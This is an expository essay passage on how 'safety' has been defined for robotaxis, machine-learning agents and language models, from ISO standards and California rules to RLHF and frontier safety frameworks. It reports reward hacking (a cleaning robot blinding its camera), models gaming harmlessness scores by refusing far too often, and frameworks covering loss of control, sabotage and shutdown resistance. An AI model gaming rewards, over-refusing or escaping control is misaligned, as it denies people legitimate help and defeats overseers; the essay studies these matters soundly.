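They compare their proposal with three existing standards. The two international ones, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, concern injury to people. UL 4600, an American standard specifically for autonomous vehicles, already defines loss more broadly. The table applies the proposal and the three standards to a robotaxi that cannot interpret the street ahead, stops as its designers intended, and blocks a fire engine.

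| Definition | How it treats the stopped car |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | There is no hazard, because nothing malfunctioned. |
| ISO 21448 | The specification may be insufficient, but someone must recognise that the stop could lead to an injury. |
| UL 4600 | Injury or property damage from the fire is a loss. The company decides how to argue that the risk is acceptable. |
| Koopman and Widen | The obstruction can itself be a loss, and the car can break a constraint even if nobody is hurt. |

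UL 4600 largely covers the case of a driverless car delaying a fire engine. If the delay lets a fire destroy an empty house, the loss counts as harm under UL 4600, but not under the two ISO standards, which cover only injuries to people. UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up all the risks a vehicle poses, and it requires companies to keep looking for new ones after release. But each company writes its own safety case, a structured argument that its vehicle is safe, and has considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means. A company that never thinks of fire engines may still write a coherent safety case.

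Under the new definitions, an engineer wouldn't have to estimate how far the fire spread during the delay. The fire department could ask for a rule requiring robotaxis to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine approaches with its lights and siren on, even if the software detects no danger of a collision. Another rule could keep robotaxis off a street where one has already gotten stuck.

Koopman and Widen would rather change the old definitions than rely on engineers to read them generously. A generous reading could, in principle, give the same result, but they doubt engineers would choose it, because a company that mainly wants to comply will pick whichever reading costs least.

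### Objections to the wider definition

Koopman and Widen concede that no design team can predict everything a car will do to a city, and say it would be unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk before release. Rules about behaviour make the task easier by replacing a long calculation with a simple instruction, but somebody still has to think of the instruction. A rule about fire engines was easy to write after 74 incidents. A list of rules can also omit harms that nobody has complained about.

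The broadest part of Koopman and Widen's definition of a safety problem covers the possibility that robotaxis will draw passengers away from buses and trains. Cars are far more dangerous per passenger than public transport, so total deaths could rise even if each robotaxi drove as well as a person. The argument is plausible, but fares and city budgets affect the result as much as the car does, and an ordinary taxi company could have the same effect. This part of the definition is also the hardest to test. Engineers can check on a test track whether a robotaxi moves for a fire engine, but they have no comparable way to test what it will do to a bus route.

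Constraints can also conflict. When an ambulance arrived, the Cruise car would have had to move under a rule to clear the lane for emergency vehicles, but stay where it was under a rule to protect an injured pedestrian. The second rule should obviously take priority here, but other conflicts will be less clear. If a car must meet every constraint to be acceptable, each group whose demands become constraints has something close to a veto. For most of his example constraints, Koopman softens this by asking only that a car do about as well as a competent human driver.

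Precise rules are easier to test, but they also have critics. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the bill would impose "rigid, prescriptive rules" where regulators should set performance standards. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. This works well for braking distance but is less helpful for obstruction until someone decides what result to measure.

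### What regulators now count

In the United Kingdom, the official law reform bodies recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles be allowed to qualify in either of two ways. A vehicle could gain type approval by passing set tests before sale, under the standards of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, or it could meet at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection. The law reform bodies also advised against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, which is close to Koopman and Widen's position. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. A careful driver makes way for an ambulance, so a British regulator could count obstruction under that test without a new definition of harm. Type approval under the UN standards suits behaviour that an independent tester can reproduce, so it is easier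 to apply to a sensor or a brake than to a car's effect on a city's emergency services.

American federal regulators have traditionally looked for vehicles that break a specific standard, or for a defect they can link to a pattern of losses. In July 2026 NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). This extended the agency's usual method to events that need not involve a crash. Later that month Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced a bill to create national standards on the subject (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*).

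California has written the most detailed rules. In 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, the legislature passed a law on how robotaxis deal with emergency crews. The DMV included it in new regulations in April 2026, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies applying for permits must also prepare a safety case. Since July 2026, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

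The new regulations replaced disengagement reports with several others, including reports of "immobilizations". For each immobilization, a company must state how many minutes the car was stationary, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A robotaxi that waits at a dark traffic signal for half an hour and then drives off by itself would seem not to count, even though it could obstruct traffic just as much.

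The DMV also gained penalties short of taking away a permit, such as limits on where and when a fleet may drive. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that the cars had not hit anything, which would have been a good defence under the older definitions. But the DMV was concerned that the cars kept driving into places where people were working.

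On 30 September 2026 the governor signed the bill that the Reason Foundation had objected to. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), describes stalled robotaxis that block traffic as a direct threat to emergency response. From July 2028, companies must immediately send a technician when a car is stuck or an emergency official asks for help. They must also give the DMV quarterly records of obstructions and response times, and the DMV will publish summaries for each manufacturer.

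Cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician as required, and up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with an emergency. The larger penalty applies only if the interference lasts more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician, so a robotaxi that holds up a fire engine for four minutes will not incur it.

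## From accidents in learning agents to harmful text, 2016 to 2022

Robot and car engineers could study past deaths when they drew up their lists of failures. The researchers who listed failures for machine learning in 2016 wrote mostly about accidents that had not happened yet, involving agents, which are programs that choose actions and learn from the results. Language models only produce text, and people began to call their failures safety problems a few years later for other reasons, chiefly propaganda, abuse and prejudice. By 2022 developers had combined the two lines of work in a method for training models to give "harmless" replies.

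### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In the mid-2010s, public debate about the dangers of AI often turned to superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative". He was announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make the discussion less speculative. The paper defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real AI system. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system does something harmful and unexpected.

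Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and to reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, so the system has to learn from a few samples or from a substitute that is easier to measure. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still do damage while it is learning or when conditions differ from those in its training. They illustrate these five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and suggest experiments for each.

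| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Have an agent move a block past vases that nobody told it to avoid, with a new layout each time |
| Reward hacking | Disable its camera so that it sees no mess | Put an agent in a simulated world where it can distort its own perceptions |
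| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because nobody can check every decision | Show the agent its score on only 10% of its attempts |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build toy worlds with dangers that a careful agent could foresee |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | Test whether a speech recogniser knows when noise or accents make it unreliable |

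The experiments let researchers test a philosophical worry in the laboratory. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, connect the side-effects problem to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips because it values nothing else. Nobody can run that experiment, but a student can put an agent in a simulated room and count the vases it breaks.

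Amodei and colleagues also show how hard even the small version is. One simple remedy is to subtract a penalty for disturbing the room:

reward = progress on the task − λ × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how far the room has changed, and λ sets how much the change counts. The robot now has a reason to spare the vase, but also to stop an office worker from moving a chair, because anyone's changes lower its reward. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing may be dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. The choice of d also matters, since one measure might treat a spinning fan as constant and another as always changing.

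A researcher can make progress on d without asking who owns the vase. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They write that side effects stand in for what matters, harm to other people's interests, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect everyone likes. Such harm is close to the "negative societal externalities" that Koopman and Widen later wanted car engineers to count. A simulated room is least useful for studying this part of the problem because it has no occupants whose interests could be harmed.

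Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics. They strongly supported research on these topics and said that many overlapped with accidents, but left them out as a division of labour. They also remarked that people often used the name "AI safety" for accident risk, so the name went with the accident research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the paper set the field's early technical agenda.

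### Three problems in real deployments

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with failures of systems that companies had put into use. Although it is dated 2024, their short workshop paper discusses nothing later than 2020.

For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose Uber's fatal crash in Tempe and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016, in which the driver-assistance system failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. They argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where anyone should have expected failures. Both companies had safeguards, but people did not use them as the designers had assumed. A person could take over in either car, but the Tesla driver relied too much on the automation to do so in time. Uber's managers could review videos of their drivers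 but rarely did.

They overstate their case by calling Uber's poor safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash, since the NTSB ranked it behind the driver's inattention. Their argument still holds, because both causes concern supervision, not how an algorithm explores. The crash killed Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in a test, so it also raises a question that the cleaning robot example doesn't: who may decide that collecting data is worth a risk to strangers?

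Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that put customers' privacy at risk by using their data. Subscribers sued over the exposure of private records, and Netflix cancelled a planned contest. American law protects video records unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled it without that protection. They point out that worries about screen addiction, which carry less legal risk, had not yet meaningfully changed what companies do.

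The 2016 definition treats an accident as a departure from what the designer intended, so it leaves out harm that the designer foresaw and accepted, as this case shows. ISO 26262 has the same gap because it defines a malfunction relative to the designers' intentions. Raji and Dobbe would also count harm done in building a system, such as the exploitation of badly paid workers who label disturbing material, or the use of millions of people's photographs to train face recognition.

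The third case, which illustrates scalable oversight, is a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Doctors later revised the guidelines for lung cancer after a promising new drug was approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe say the project closed as a result, but this cannot be right, because they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure. The case still fits the 2016 vocabulary well, because the journals were an easily available substitute for what the hospital cared about. Raji and Dobbe add that the people in charge could have concluded that machine learning was the wrong tool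 for this job.

Raji and Dobbe picked cases to suit their argument and covered only three of the five problems, so their paper can't show how often the old vocabulary fails. Amodei and colleagues could also reply that they were writing more about future agents than about film recommendations. But Raji and Dobbe are right that the vocabulary reflects the designer's point of view. It includes precise terms for a robot that departs from its designer's wishes, but none for a pedestrian or a subscriber who objects to those wishes.

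### Holding back GPT-2

The 2016 agenda barely discussed language models. In their section on distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues mention that a language model could produce offensive text. They also write that systems that only give people recommendations usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Less than three years later, OpenAI decided that a text generator was too risky to publish in full.

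GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and had learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that GPT-2 could be used maliciously for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper, helped write the announcement, but it raised a different kind of worry. GPT-2 could help a propagandist because it worked well, and any harm would follow from the propagandist's intentions, not from a designer's mistake. The 2016 paper had put this kind of harm under "abuse", among its related topics.

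OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and finally the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during this period OpenAI divided possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI then monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns.

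Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misuse, few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by May. OpenAI's warning may therefore have interested some people in misuse for the first time, although those people seemed to lack the skill to do much. Solaiman and colleagues admit that their search could reveal little about the most capable groups, since government agencies do not plan operations on public forums.

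Some people thought the delay was unwise. The article *OpenAI*, in the online magazine The Gradient, asked the company to publish the model and described the flurry of press stories about AI too dangerous to release. The company conceded that other researchers could reproduce its results, and students did so before the nine months were over.

Solaiman and colleagues also looked for bias in GPT-2's output and found that it tended to associate "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. They called this work exploratory and noted that there were no standard methods for analysing bias. Companies needed a numerical measure to compare one model with the next.

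### A score for toxic text

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, supplied one. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had five language models complete the first half. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. Perspective API, a program developed by Google's Jigsaw unit to detect abusive comments, then gave each continuation a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that it was toxic. Two figures summarised the results:

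- the expected maximum toxicity, which is the worst score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts
- the probability of toxicity, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more

Given 25 attempts at each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, produced something toxic at least once for 87% of toxic prompts and even for 50% of harmless ones. The test was severe because it recorded the worst of the 25 attempts. If every harmless prompt had carried the same risk, a model that wrote something toxic in only 2.7% of attempts would have reached 50%, since 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ ≈ 0.5. Focusing on the worst case makes sense for a product with many users, because some of them will see it.

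Gehman and colleagues used an automatic scorer, Perspective, because they also wanted to measure at least 80 gigabytes of training text, far more than people could read. Perspective treats a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A definition written for moderating comments thus became a safety measure for language models. Perspective would give a polite lie about a vaccine a low toxicity score, but it might give a high one to a sentence such as "I'm a gay man" because, as Gehman and colleagues acknowledged, programs of this kind had learned to associate the names of minorities with abuse.

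Other developers soon adopted the test. In *GLaM* (2021), Google researchers tested a new model with the same prompts and scorer, and wrote that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem for an application.

The clearest evidence of the test's limits came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) combined three remedies: removing toxic documents from the training data, discarding toxic drafts and steering the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. For harmless prompts, the probability of toxicity fell from 44% to 1%. Human raters agreed that these methods made the text less toxic.

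But the raters also found that most of the text that still scored high after strong filtering was not toxic. When the researchers filtered the training data most strictly, 30.2% of the model's high-scoring outputs contained the word "gay". The filtered model was also worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was greater for text about women than about men, and for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had tested for the same problem a few months earlier, using tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers had reduced one harm but introduced a social harm that the toxicity score could not measure.

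Welbl and colleagues wrote that some biases appear only statistically, over many samples, and that they had not addressed these.

### Longer lists

Two works from the same year listed many more things that could go wrong. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) begins with environmental harm, citing an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure was an extreme case, but training BERT, an ordinary model, once still took about as much energy as a flight across America.

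Bender and colleagues' larger question is whether it is fair for Maldivians to bear part of the environmental harm from ever larger English models. The Maldives may be largely under water by 2100, and nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. No one could trace a flood to a particular model, but this is typical of cumulative harm and doesn't justify ignoring it. Because the harm can't be traced this way, the argument supports reporting and reducing energy use across the industry better than it supports rejecting any one model.

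Bender and colleagues also examined the training text. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users in a 2016 survey were men. Developers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words were about sex, and they included "twink", slang for a young gay man, so the filter probably also removed pages that gay people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues saw a similar weakness in testing for bias, because a tester must decide in advance which groups to check. Testers usually started from categories in American law, such as race and gender, and could miss a group that suffers discrimination elsewhere.

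The title refers to their view that language models string words together without understanding them. That view has held up less well than their points about energy and data, which do not depend on it. They also worried that readers tend to find meaning and intention in fluent text, whether or not any exists.

In December 2021 DeepMind published a taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), with six areas of risk:

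- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, including worse performance for some languages and social groups
- information hazards, such as leaking private facts or guessing them correctly
- misinformation, including poor medical or legal advice
- malicious uses, such as cheaper and more effective disinformation
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as misplaced trust in a system that talks like a person
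- harms from automation, unequal access and damage to the environment

The taxonomy covered social, cumulative and relational harms as well as insults and leaked phone numbers. It grouped them all under the heading of risk, though it gave engineers nothing to optimise. The British guide to robot ethics had covered similar ground in 2016 but left safety to other standards.

### How "harmless" became a training target

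A model that predicts web text will imitate whatever the web contains, and developers wanted assistants that behaved better. The method that spread was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the version that matters here, it has four steps:

1. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, writes to the model and receives two replies.
2. The worker picks the better reply. When the subject is harm, this means deciding which of the two is less harmful.
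3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any reply a score.
4. The developer trains the language model to write replies that score well.

In a common form of step 3, the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the developer adjusts it so that this formula predicts the workers' choices:

P(worker prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of workers will prefer A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. The comparisons therefore show which reply is less harmful, but not whether either is acceptable.

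The idea came from the other line of research, where Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016, as a form of scalable oversight, that a program could learn to predict human evaluations and stand in for people who had no time to evaluate everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the method is useful because people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. It also risks reward hacking. Refusals seldom look harmful, so a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing far too often.

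When Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless in this way in 2022, it largely let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. The company therefore didn't have to write a definition that would suit everyone, but the working definition of safety became what a group of temporary workers, reading quickly, found objectionable.

### From six areas to one reply

Nobody had to reject DeepMind's taxonomy for most of it to drop out. Each feature of the method removed something.

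The developer was training the model's replies, so it did not count harms as safety problems unless they appeared in a reply. This excluded the electricity a model uses, which is the same whether its answer is kind or cruel, and the loss of translators' jobs, which happens because the model's translations are good.

The worker saw only two replies to one message, so patterns across many replies stayed hidden. Suppose a model asked for a story about a surgeon makes the surgeon a man nine times out of ten. Both replies in a pair will usually feature a man, and neither will be offensive, so the worker will choose between them on some other ground. Comparing pairs therefore misses bias that appears only over many samples, which Welbl and colleagues had also set aside.

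The worker also judged each reply immediately, so the judgments left out relational harm, such as a year of warm replies drawing a lonely person away from friends. Most harms from human-computer interaction are relational.

The remaining harms, such as misinformation, counted only if the worker noticed them. Someone who isn't a pharmacist may think a confident error about a drug dose is more helpful than a cautious, correct answer.

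Finally, the reward model merged everyone's choices into one score. Welbl and colleagues had found only fair agreement among people rating toxicity, 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters may disagree because some are careless or because they really do differ in what they find harmful. Bender and colleagues cite research in which men and women judged online sexual harassment quite differently. Combining the choices into a single score treats both kinds of disagreement as noise and favors the majority view among the workers.

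The test of safety that survived was whether a stranger reading a single reply at the time would think it worse than the alternative. This test covers insults, threats and open help with crimes reasonably well. These are serious harms, and reducing them was worthwhile.

The reasons for the narrowing were mostly practical. Labels were easy to collect: Welbl and colleagues trained their raters in about an hour and needed only 49 of them, whereas a study of dependence would have had to follow users for months. Replies to the same message were also easier to compare than users or labour markets, because they differed in little except what the model wrote. And developers could fix replies themselves by retraining the model when raters disliked an answer. Retraining couldn't fix harm to the economy, and it would use more electricity. The robot committees had settled on pain thresholds for similar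 reasons.

Labeling harmful text was hard on the people who did it, because they had to read threats and slurs. DeepMind let its raters opt out, mix the task with other work and use support services, and some did opt out. Raji and Dobbe describe much worse conditions for data workers elsewhere. Harmlessness scores measure only the text, so they don't reflect these effects on workers.

### What came next

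These results describe old models, and developers have since changed most of the methods. They now train models on judgements from other models as well as from people, which lets a company apply written principles in place of each worker's own sense of harm. Tests with more categories have replaced toxicity scores, and they include whether a model will give instructions for making dangerous chemicals. From 2023, the largest developers adopted policies called frontier safety frameworks, which tie their strongest safeguards to such capabilities.

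The five problems of 2016 stayed in use longer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduced AI safety with the example of the household cleaning robot that breaks valuables, then discussed a 2022 survey that had widened the field to include monitoring and systemic effects.

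## Dangerous capabilities become the core of AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In 2016 the standard example of an AI safety problem was a cleaning robot that broke a vase. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

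Signing did not commit anyone to a view on other harms, but some prominent researchers ranked them lower. Two did so in interviews that year, which Silva (2026) quotes in *Whose Safety?*. The physicist Max Tegmark, asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Tegmark's remark would be true after extinction, but how a government should divide its attention before then depends on how likely extinction is and on whether work on one danger takes anything away from work on the other.

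In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and also mentioned bias and privacy among the matters to address. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, challenged the summit's emphasis while in Britain. As Wang (2024) recounts in *Contesting AI Safety*, she asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

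Wang also compares two American definitions of safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the harms a safe system should avoid, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either definition and fail the other. California's governor vetoed the bill, but by then the largest developers had written a similar list of dangers into their own rules for releasing models. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

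### From a test to a release decision

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Such a framework is a conditional promise. The company names a dangerous capability and undertakes to have certain protections ready once a model has it. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can illustrate the steps:

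1. The company describes a threat scenario. Here, someone with an undergraduate science degree tries to make a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
2. Testers find out how much the model would help. They can set it problems that usually defeat a beginner, or compare volunteers who use the model with volunteers who have only a search engine.
3. The company compares the results with a trigger, which in this case is that the model could "significantly help" such a person.
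4. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Anthropic's include programs that screen conversations for weapons work, rewards for people who report ways around the screening, and security against theft of the model.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model's release only if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold and the safeguards were in place. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. The policy had no threshold for bias, so even a poor result on a test of racial bias would not have changed the terms of a release.

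Some thresholds describe things that nobody has yet seen. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research in two ways. It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or it could plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. That progress compounds. If developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 18.

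Applying the phrase "significantly help" takes far more judgement than checking a robot's contact limit with a force gauge, and the developer usually makes that judgement about its own product. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its policy now calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, much as UL 4600 calls for the maker of a driverless car to present a safety case. One outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

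Companies have also loosened the obligations that a threshold triggers. OpenAI at first said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the revised rules it can release a model with a "high" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for Anthropic to admit such constraints than to retain promises it would not fulfil. That may be right, but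 competitors' behaviour now helps to determine how much risk a company will accept.

### What the frameworks include

The three best-known frameworks overlap heavily. The table draws on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Company | Dangerous capabilities include | Where other harms go |
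|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with unintended goals; automated research | Its usage policy and its research on societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Help with biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | For persuasion, rules on use and monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Google's AI Principles and its other responsibility practices |

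OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second group of "research categories", which it studies without the triggers used for the first group. According to the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified what it would do about a model that reached its highest level, "critical". The review also points out that a high score triggers safeguards against misalignment only if it is for cyberattack.

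All three companies set a very high threshold for severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic means harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says that it considers other risks important too, but wants to keep the policy focused on the worst ones.

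Silva found two exceptions among other companies' published frameworks. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. A business that screens job applicants with Cohere's model could be sued if the model discriminated, so Cohere probably has a commercial reason to check for discrimination. NVIDIA's committee review is a weaker response than a safeguard decided in advance, but it shows that a frontier framework can include discrimination and attach a consequence to it.

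Legislators have since built on the frameworks, and GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the resulting laws. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up slowly, even when the total exceeds the threshold, as with sixty separate deaths over a year.

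### The dispute over persuasion

Companies agree that biological weapons belong on the list of dangerous capabilities, but they disagree about persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked categories, with cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three categories.

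In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its published rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. The same revision introduced five criteria, all of which a capability must meet to be tracked. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

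Persuasion fits these criteria poorly. Propaganda is old, so it is hard to show that a model adds something new. An election campaign also works through many messages over weeks, so opponents have time to reply. But a lost election may be impossible to reverse, and the effects of a successful disinformation campaign are not trivial. Fortune reported that experts were split over the revision as a whole. Some praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to new threats, such as AI that copies itself or evades safeguards. Others, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised concerns.

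By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold, for harmful manipulation five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind presented the threshold as a way to put its research on manipulation into practice. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants.

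Google DeepMind (2026) describes how such an evaluation works. Researchers recruit participants, record their attitudes on a subject, and randomly assign each person to one of three conditions: material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a model that the researchers steer less directly. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on their beliefs, and explain the experiment. They measure both efficacy, which is how much the model changes people, and propensity, which is how readily it uses manipulative methods.

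Because participants were assigned at random, a difference between the groups is hard to explain by anything except the model. The experiment also weakens the argument that nobody can measure manipulation before release. But such an experiment measures change over one study, not over a year of conversations, and people who know they are in a study may behave differently from voters or patients. Google DeepMind itself calls the threshold exploratory.

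The European Union gave a third answer in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The drafters started from the Act, which counts serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole as systemic risks, whether or not anyone dies. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination. The final code leaves it off the list, but developers must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

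By signing the code, OpenAI accepted a duty to assess manipulation for the European market, a few months after it had dropped persuasion from its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the EU code and California law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A company may therefore examine risks that it has chosen not to track in its own framework.

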